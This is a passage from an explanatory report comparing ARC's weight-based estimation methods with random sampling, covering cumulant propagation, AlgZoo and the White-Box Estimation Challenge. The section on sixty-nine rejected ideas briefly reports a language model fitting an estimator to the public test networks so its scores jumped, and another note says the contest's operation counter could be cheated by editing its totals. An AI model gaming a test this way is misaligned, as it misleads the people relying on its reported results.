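3. Use the coefficients to calculate the number's average, its variance and further statistics of this kind, each of which is an infinite sum.
4. Work out the network's average output from those statistics.

A network with 100 inputs has 100^3, or a million, coefficients of degree three if each ordering of the inputs counts separately. If it has a million hidden neurons, v also has a million weights, so π would have to be at least that large to hold them. ARC calculates that all the coefficients G needs will fit as long as G is compared with fewer random samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes that E can learn these coefficients during gradient descent.

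The infinite sums are the unsolved part. If the hidden layer is huge compared with the number of inputs, G has time to approximate the sums by brute force. If the layer is large but not huge, G needs a faster method. ARC was looking for ways to recognise terms too small to matter, so that G could skip them.

Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case. The hidden neurons never change during training, so the network can't learn new features, only a new way of combining random ones. ARC also thought the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity.

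#### From random to trained networks

For wide random networks, ARC now has a method that doesn't need π. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of gradient descent, so that the advice identifies for G which of the more complicated statistics have become important. ARC expects this to be much harder than the base case.

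Wu and colleagues also tried the random-network method for training. They took a random network with layers of 16 neurons and trained a smaller one, with layers of eight, to imitate it. They estimated the average difference between the two networks from their weights, without running examples, and reduced it by gradient descent. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with about the same compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest the estimates may have been less accurate because their accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights. They also think a method for trained networks will probably need access to the training trajectory.

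One proposal for the inductive step uses compression. Suppose π is a much shorter program that can quickly reconstruct the network's weights. If π has captured all the structure, what remains should look random, so an estimator designed for random programs could work on π instead of on the original weights. G would only have to check that π reconstructs the network.

ARC doesn't know whether a search running alongside training would have enough time to find the shorter program. The proposal also fails in its original form if the network first applies a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The structure might then be in the result of that calculation, where a shorter description of the weights wouldn't reveal it.

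#### Tiny networks analysed by hand

ARC's *AlgZoo* gives an idea of how hard fully trained networks are, even without a limit on the search. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers tried to estimate the accuracy of three of them from the weights:

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | Result of the analysis |
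|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, they divided the possible inputs into a few regions and checked each one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so for inputs of three numbers they also had to use approximate symmetries in the weights. In the largest of the three networks, they worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do, such as one that tracks the largest number seen before the most recent one. Most of the others had too many strong connections to separate, and the small errors in each approximation became harder to ignore.

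The researchers did all of this by hand on finished networks, so their work doesn't test whether an algorithm could do better by watching the training. ARC thinks matching sampling on the 432-weight network would be a major breakthrough and would probably require a mainly algorithmic method. In the 2026 discussion of *Returning to ARC*, the collection as a whole was still unexplained. ARC was prepared to abandon any method whose compute grew faster than training compute.

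ARC acknowledges in its 2026 overview that it does not yet have a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to turn a network's structure into advice. It expects good toy examples to help a great deal, and would see continued failure to find any as a serious warning sign.

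## Which explanations have beaten random sampling, and under which accounting?

Explanations are most likely to beat random sampling for rare events, because sampling needs more runs as the event gets rarer, while the search for an explanation doesn't necessarily take longer.

For the Alignment Research Center's detector, which needs three independent one-in-a-million conditions to hold at once, plain sampling takes about 10^18 runs and estimating the conditions separately takes about 3 × 10^6. Now suppose the search for this structure took as much compute as training a network on 10^13 tokens, or 3 × 10^13 single-token passes. If each input is one token long, the totals for a single question are

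S + u ≈ 3 × 10^13 + 3 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^13

b ≈ 10^18

The explanation takes less than a thirty-thousandth of the compute even under one-off accounting, so it wins under all three rules.

Neither number of runs gives an accurate estimate. A million runs per condition has a 75% chance of missing at least one condition entirely, which makes the estimate zero. For a relative error of about 10%, the structural estimate needs around 9 × 10^8 runs and plain sampling needs 10^20. The explanation then beats sampling by a factor of about three million. With only two conditions, sampling would need 10^14 runs and the explanation would beat it by a factor of three, while with one condition sampling would win.

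### What if the conditions aren't quite independent?

The estimate of 10^-18 depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one phrase triggers all three and appears in one input in 10^12. Each condition then becomes more common by only one part in a million, too little to notice, but the detector flags about one input in 10^12, a million times as many as estimated.

Running the network 10^12 times to look for such a phrase would add only about 3% to the compute spent on the search. A phrase that appears in one input in 10^15 would still make the estimate a thousand times too low, but finding it would take 10^15 runs, over thirty times the original search. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from the network's structure, because confirming independence by sampling would take as much compute as the sampling it was meant to replace.

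Independence also has to hold for the inputs on which the estimates will be used. The Alignment Research Center wants to use them in adversarial training, where one process looks for a distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes more likely and another changes the model to make them less likely. The first process would shift the inputs towards phrases like the one above. Both processes also constantly change what has to be estimated. In the Alignment Research Center's plan for trained networks, developers would train the model against the estimate, so they would need a new estimate whenever the weights changed. That makes N large, but only if updating the explanation takes little compute.

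ARC has studied the problem of finding the probability that a random direction in n-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of each of k other random directions. If the k directions were exactly perpendicular to one another, the k conditions would be independent and the probability would be 2^-k. Random directions are only roughly perpendicular, so the conditions are slightly dependent and the probability varies with the particular set of directions. An algorithm can work out how dependent the conditions are.

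ARC's algorithm estimates how often a set of conditions all hold. It starts with the constant function 1. For each condition, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, then replaces the product with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree. Finally, it calculates the last polynomial's average exactly. The available compute determines the degree, which is two with 100 dimensions and enough compute for 10,000 samples. ARC reports that the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice. The problem is a first step towards deeper networks because it is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer random network outputs all zeros.

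### Random networks

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation for networks with several layers. Their networks have L hidden layers of n neurons each, with random weights, and the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The task is to estimate the average of each output over the inputs, for one particular set of weights.

Cumulants are summary statistics of the activations. A first-order cumulant is a mean, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The higher orders measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The basic algorithm has five steps:

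1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the inputs. Their means are 0, their variances are 1 and all their other cumulants are 0.
3. Pass the cumulants through the first layer's weights W. This step is exact: the means μ become Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and an order-k cumulant takes k multiplications by W.
4. Pass them through the activation function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The algorithm approximates ReLU by a polynomial that fits it well for normally distributed values, then uses the polynomial's coefficients to calculate the new cumulants.
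5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer and return the means of the outputs.

In the first layer, each neuron adds up n inputs with random weights of variance 2/n. The sum is exactly normal, with mean 0 and variance close to 2. After ReLU, the mean is √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.56 and the variance is about 0.68. The next layer adds up many of these values, so its sums are only approximately normal. In wider networks the sums are closer to normal, so the algorithm's error from ignoring high orders is smaller.

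A direct version of step 4 fails because of cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. If two neurons have covariance C before ReLU, their covariance afterwards is about C/4 + 0.04C², plus smaller terms. At width 256, C is typically around 0.125, so the second term is about 2% of the first. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 2, so using C/4 alone gives 0.5 instead of 0.68, and widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the cumulants with repeated neurons separately, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

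#### The theoretical claim

For a network of width n and a target squared error of ε², plain sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times less. At width 256, that would be a factor of 256, ignoring constant factors.

The speed comes partly from storing the cumulants compactly. The third-order cumulants of n neurons form a table of n³ numbers, or about 16.8 million for 256 neurons. The fast version stores them as factors whose size grows with n² and gets the same answer.

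The proof applies to networks of fixed depth whose width grows without limit, and to fairly small target errors. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues think they could extend it to other functions, but the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

#### The measurements

They measured the true averages by running each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) inputs, then compared estimates at equal numbers of operations. At width 256, the fast versions gave these results:

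| Hidden layers | Squared error compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once K reached 4 |

On networks with four hidden layers, the paper's best algorithms beat random sampling across compute budgets spanning a factor of ten million. They also beat quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly and reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10 compared with random sampling.

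The algorithm's advantage was even larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, and gave the K = 3 algorithm about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that budget is useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities near 1.8 × 10^-6, a hundred times lower. Plain sampling needs about 6 million runs to match that accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times the compute.

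These figures count operations. ARC reports that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, but it made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware.

#### Why depth is a problem

Each layer receives slightly wrong cumulants from the one before and adds an approximation of its own. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times

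(L/n)^K

With K = 3, doubling the depth makes the error up to eight times as large. It also quadruples the fast version's compute but only doubles sampling's, so the lead over sampling shrinks about sixteenfold. A 1,000-fold lead with two hidden layers would fall to about 60-fold with four layers and about 4-fold with eight. This is close to the measured results, although the error formula is only an upper limit and is unproven.

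The method needs no search, but only because random weights have no learned structure to find. Its comparison with random sampling therefore comes out the same under all three accounting rules. The method also needs inputs with a known mathematical distribution, which ordinary text doesn't have. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a program that generates realistic inputs from random noise as part of the network, which would also make the network deeper.

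### A contest with free precomputation

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

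An entry is a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron. AIcrowd counts the program's operations and calculates

score = squared error in the last layer × max(floor, operations used / budget)

Lower scores are better. The floor, which was 0.5 in the warm-up round and 0.1 in Phase 1, limits the reward for using very little compute. An entry that exceeds the budget on a network has its estimates replaced with zeros.

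Plain sampling's error is inversely proportional to its compute, so it gets the same score whether it uses the whole budget or a fifth of it. The score therefore measures how much compute a method needs for a given accuracy, which makes it a fair test of u against b.

The contest uses free-search accounting, so it doesn't count S. Entrants may upload trained weights, lookup tables and other precomputed files with their program, however much compute went into producing them. To guard against stored answers, AIcrowd decides the final ranking on new networks generated from a secret random seed, so the files can hold only what random networks of that shape have in common.

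The settings changed considerably between phases, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10^11 | 2^41 ≈ 2.2 × 10^12 |
| Plain samples within the budget | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Time limit per network | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
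| Computing outside AIcrowd's counter | charged by the time it took | prohibited |
| Precomputed data files | allowed | allowed |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In Phase 2, a program's own code gets 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, and the rules forbid using that time for real calculations. The organisers can also reject a data file they don't consider genuine data. Otherwise, entrants could hide part of u in the files.

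#### What worked in Phase 1

The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd. Entrants' write-ups show how large the differences were. The scores below come from the public leaderboard:

| Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in fixed directions, plus a correction from cumulants | 1.9 × 10^-7 | 9.1 × 10^-8 |
| Sampling in fixed directions | 2.4 × 10^-7 | 1.6 × 10^-7 |
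| Plain sampling | | 6.5 × 10^-7 |
| Cumulants, stabilised for 32 layers | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| Cumulants with fitted coefficients | 2.7 × 10^-6 | 1.7 × 10^-6 |

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes the entry in the second row. The entry replaces random inputs with a fixed set of directions spread very evenly through 256-dimensional space. The same set works for every network, so entrants could prepare it in advance without that compute being counted. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling without using any knowledge of a particular network's structure. It also multiplied matrices with fewer operations than the schoolbook method needs.

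*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey of the write-ups, reports another entrant's proof that such sets are nearly as good as they can be. For an idealised, infinitely wide version of the 32-layer networks, no fixed set of the same size with nonnegative weights can reduce the proof's error measure by more than about 0.02%. Doing much better requires using the network's weights in some way or spending less compute on each sample.

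Some entrants did use the weights. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a cumulant method that used only 17% of the budget, but its score was about 50% worse than plain sampling's. The entry in the last row, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, builds on Wu and colleagues' algorithm. The team fitted its coefficients on 160 public networks, checked them on 16 others and tested the method on 30 new ones. On those 30, its squared error was 77% lower than that of Wu and colleagues' K = 3 version, but sampling in fixed directions had an error nearly eight times smaller than the team's.

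Team Puffi's other entry, in the first row, sampled in fixed directions and used a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers to correct part of the sampling error. The correction reduced the final error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%) and helped on 34 of 50 networks. So knowledge of the weights was useful at this depth as an addition to sampling.

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) went further in learning a method beforehand. Pepper's contest entry carries summary statistics through all 32 layers without sampling, and relies on corrections that Pepper trained end to end. Under the contest's rules, compute was counted only after this training.

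*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* starts with an analytic estimator that tracked all the covariances but lost to plain sampling. A fairly standard improvement on sampling then scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator.

Wu and colleagues' formula suggests why cumulants did badly. It estimates their error as (L/n)³ times an unknown constant. With 32 layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 1/8, so (L/n)³ is about 0.002. The error of 65,000 plain samples, on the same scale, is about 0.000015, so sampling is much more accurate unless the constant is very small. In Phase 2, L/n is 1/64 and (L/n)³ is about 0.000004, so cumulants would be more accurate if the constant is close to 1.

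One entrant, whose experiments jamesrahenry summarises, replaced the estimated means and covariances at every layer with their true values. The method would then have scored 5.5 × 10^-8, better than anything in the table. Nobody can supply the true values in advance, but the result shows that a great deal of the error came from estimating them through 32 layers, and suggests that the cumulants themselves weren't what limited the score.

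#### How far to trust the scores

These results leave out most of the entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an earlier version of the survey, points out that entrants competing for score prizes had a reason to keep their methods private. One entrant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. AIcrowd also removed two entries from the top of the leaderboard. Their errors were lower than any published technique could explain, and AIcrowd didn't publicly explain how they worked, so they aren't evidence for any method.

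Operation counts also depend on convention. AIcrowd promised in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* to rescore earlier entries if the counting rules changed. ARC warned entrants that the counter was easy to cheat, for example by changing the totals it holds in memory.

#### Phase 2 so far

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods, and this seems to have worked. By 10 September 2026, one entrant's cumulant method had a squared error of about 2.1 × 10^-8 on the public networks, using a quarter of the budget. The top entries at the time had slightly smaller errors and used about 15% of the budget.

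The variance of a single run was about 0.04 in Phase 1. If it is similar in Phase 2, spending the whole budget on plain sampling would give a squared error of roughly 0.04 / 65,000 ≈ 6 × 10^-7. The cumulant method's error is about thirty times smaller, and it used a quarter of the compute. These networks are four times as deep as the ones on which Wu and colleagues had a clear lead.

The contest has no final results yet. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and an entrant wrote on the contest's forum that the winners will be announced on 15 November. When AIcrowd opened Phase 2, it was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on new networks.

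#### Sixty-nine rejected ideas

The contest's accounting leaves out everything that entrants tried and dropped. One Phase 1 entrant published a log of 69 such ideas, with the measurements that ruled out each one. Language models did almost all the work, including generating ideas, running experiments and writing the log.

Several families of ideas failed for measurable reasons:

- Correcting the samples with quantities whose true averages are known explained about 0.5% of the variance in the error. The entrant estimated that a competitive method needed about 40%.
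- The best purely analytic method had a squared error of 4.7 × 10^-5, compared with 2.7 × 10^-6 for the entrant's sampler. Adding fourth-order cumulants improved it by only 0.4%.
- Some methods had less random error than the sampler but added a systematic error that cancelled the gain. One of them reduced the variance by 44%, yet its systematic error was about 2,000 times too large for the reduction to pay.

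The log also records that one model's scores suddenly improved during the warm-up round. A second model found that the first had fitted the estimator to the public test networks, and the entrant then banned the practice. Later, a mistake in the code that summarised experiments reversed at least one conclusion, so the entrant advises readers to check the log's figures against the raw data.

The log doesn't include the search's total compute. If the language models had 100 billion active weights and processed a billion tokens, the search would have taken 2 × 10^20 operations. The final entry scored about 2.7 × 10^-7, so it needed a little over 40% of plain sampling's compute for the same accuracy and saved about 1.6 × 10^11 operations per network. At that rate, the savings would equal the compute spent on the search after about 1.3 billion networks.

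Compute spent developing a method belongs in a separate total from compute spent explaining any one network. If the contest counted development compute against entrants, they would have a reason to try fewer ideas. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead discourages the most excessive uses of this compute by awarding some prizes on its own judgement. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for methods that improve understanding, and give less weight to heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

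### Small trained networks

The contest networks have random weights, so success on them doesn't show that an explanation can beat sampling on a trained network. AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, is a more direct test. An explanation clearly beat sampling there only on the network with 10 weights. Size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the random networks in Phase 2 have nearly 40,000 times as many weights as the 432-weight trained network that nobody could explain well enough to match sampling.

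Even the clear win probably disappears under one-off accounting. The 10-weight network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, so random sampling needs 1.3 million runs to estimate its error rate with a relative error of 10%. If a run uses each weight once for each of the two numbers in the list, it takes about 40 operations. The whole estimate then takes about 5 × 10^7 operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Almost any computer search for an explanation would take more compute, though people did most of the work in this case.

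The same calculation for the 432-weight network gives about 2,000 runs and 2 × 10^7 operations. Sampling on networks this small takes so little compute that nobody would analyse them just to reduce it. They are useful for testing whether u can be smaller than b for any trained network, because the size of S matters only if it can.

### The cases compared

The proofs about networks that pick the largest of four numbers take far less compute than an exhaustive check, but they compare less well with random sampling. The cubic proof takes 2^25 operations, enough for about 500 runs of the network. A random sample of 500 inputs estimates the accuracy to within about 0.13 percentage points, while the accuracy guaranteed by the proof is more than four points below the true value.

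In the table below, "measured" means the result comes from published scores or operation counts, and "estimate" means at least one important number is assumed or calculated. The rows for random networks leave out the compute used to develop each method. The SAE rows compare SAEs with another way to do the same task, because none of those comparisons involved estimating an average by random sampling.

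| Explanation or method | Rival | Free-search winner | One-off winner | Amortized winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent one-in-a-million conditions | Plain sampling | Explanation (estimate) | Explanation (estimate) | Explanation (estimate) |
| Cumulants: random networks, width 256, 2 or 4 hidden layers | Plain sampling | Cumulants (measured) | Cumulants (measured) | Cumulants (measured) |
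| Cumulants with K = 4: random networks, width 256, 8 hidden layers | Plain sampling | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) |
| Cumulant entries in the table for Phase 1 | Plain sampling | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) |
| Cumulant entry in Phase 2 | Plain sampling | Cumulants (estimate) | Cumulants (estimate) | Cumulants (estimate) |
| AlgZoo, 10 weights | Plain sampling | Explanation (measured) | Sampling (estimate) | Unclear, since nobody has published S |
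| AlgZoo, 32 weights | Plain sampling | Rough tie (measured) | Sampling (estimate) | Sampling, or a tie if N is very large (estimate) |
| AlgZoo, 432 weights | Plain sampling | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) | Sampling (measured) |
| Largest-of-four proofs | Exhaustive check | Proof (measured) | Unclear, since nobody has published S | Proof for 151 networks if S is below about 2 × 10^16 operations (estimate) |
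| Largest-of-four proofs, if no guarantee is needed | Plain sampling | Sampling (estimate) | Sampling (estimate) | Sampling (estimate) |
| SAE classifiers | Linear classifiers | Linear classifiers (measured) | Linear classifiers (measured) | Linear classifiers (measured) |
| SAE comparisons of text collections | Language model with 70 billion weights | SAE (estimate) | Language model (estimate) | SAE after about 170 comparisons (estimate) |
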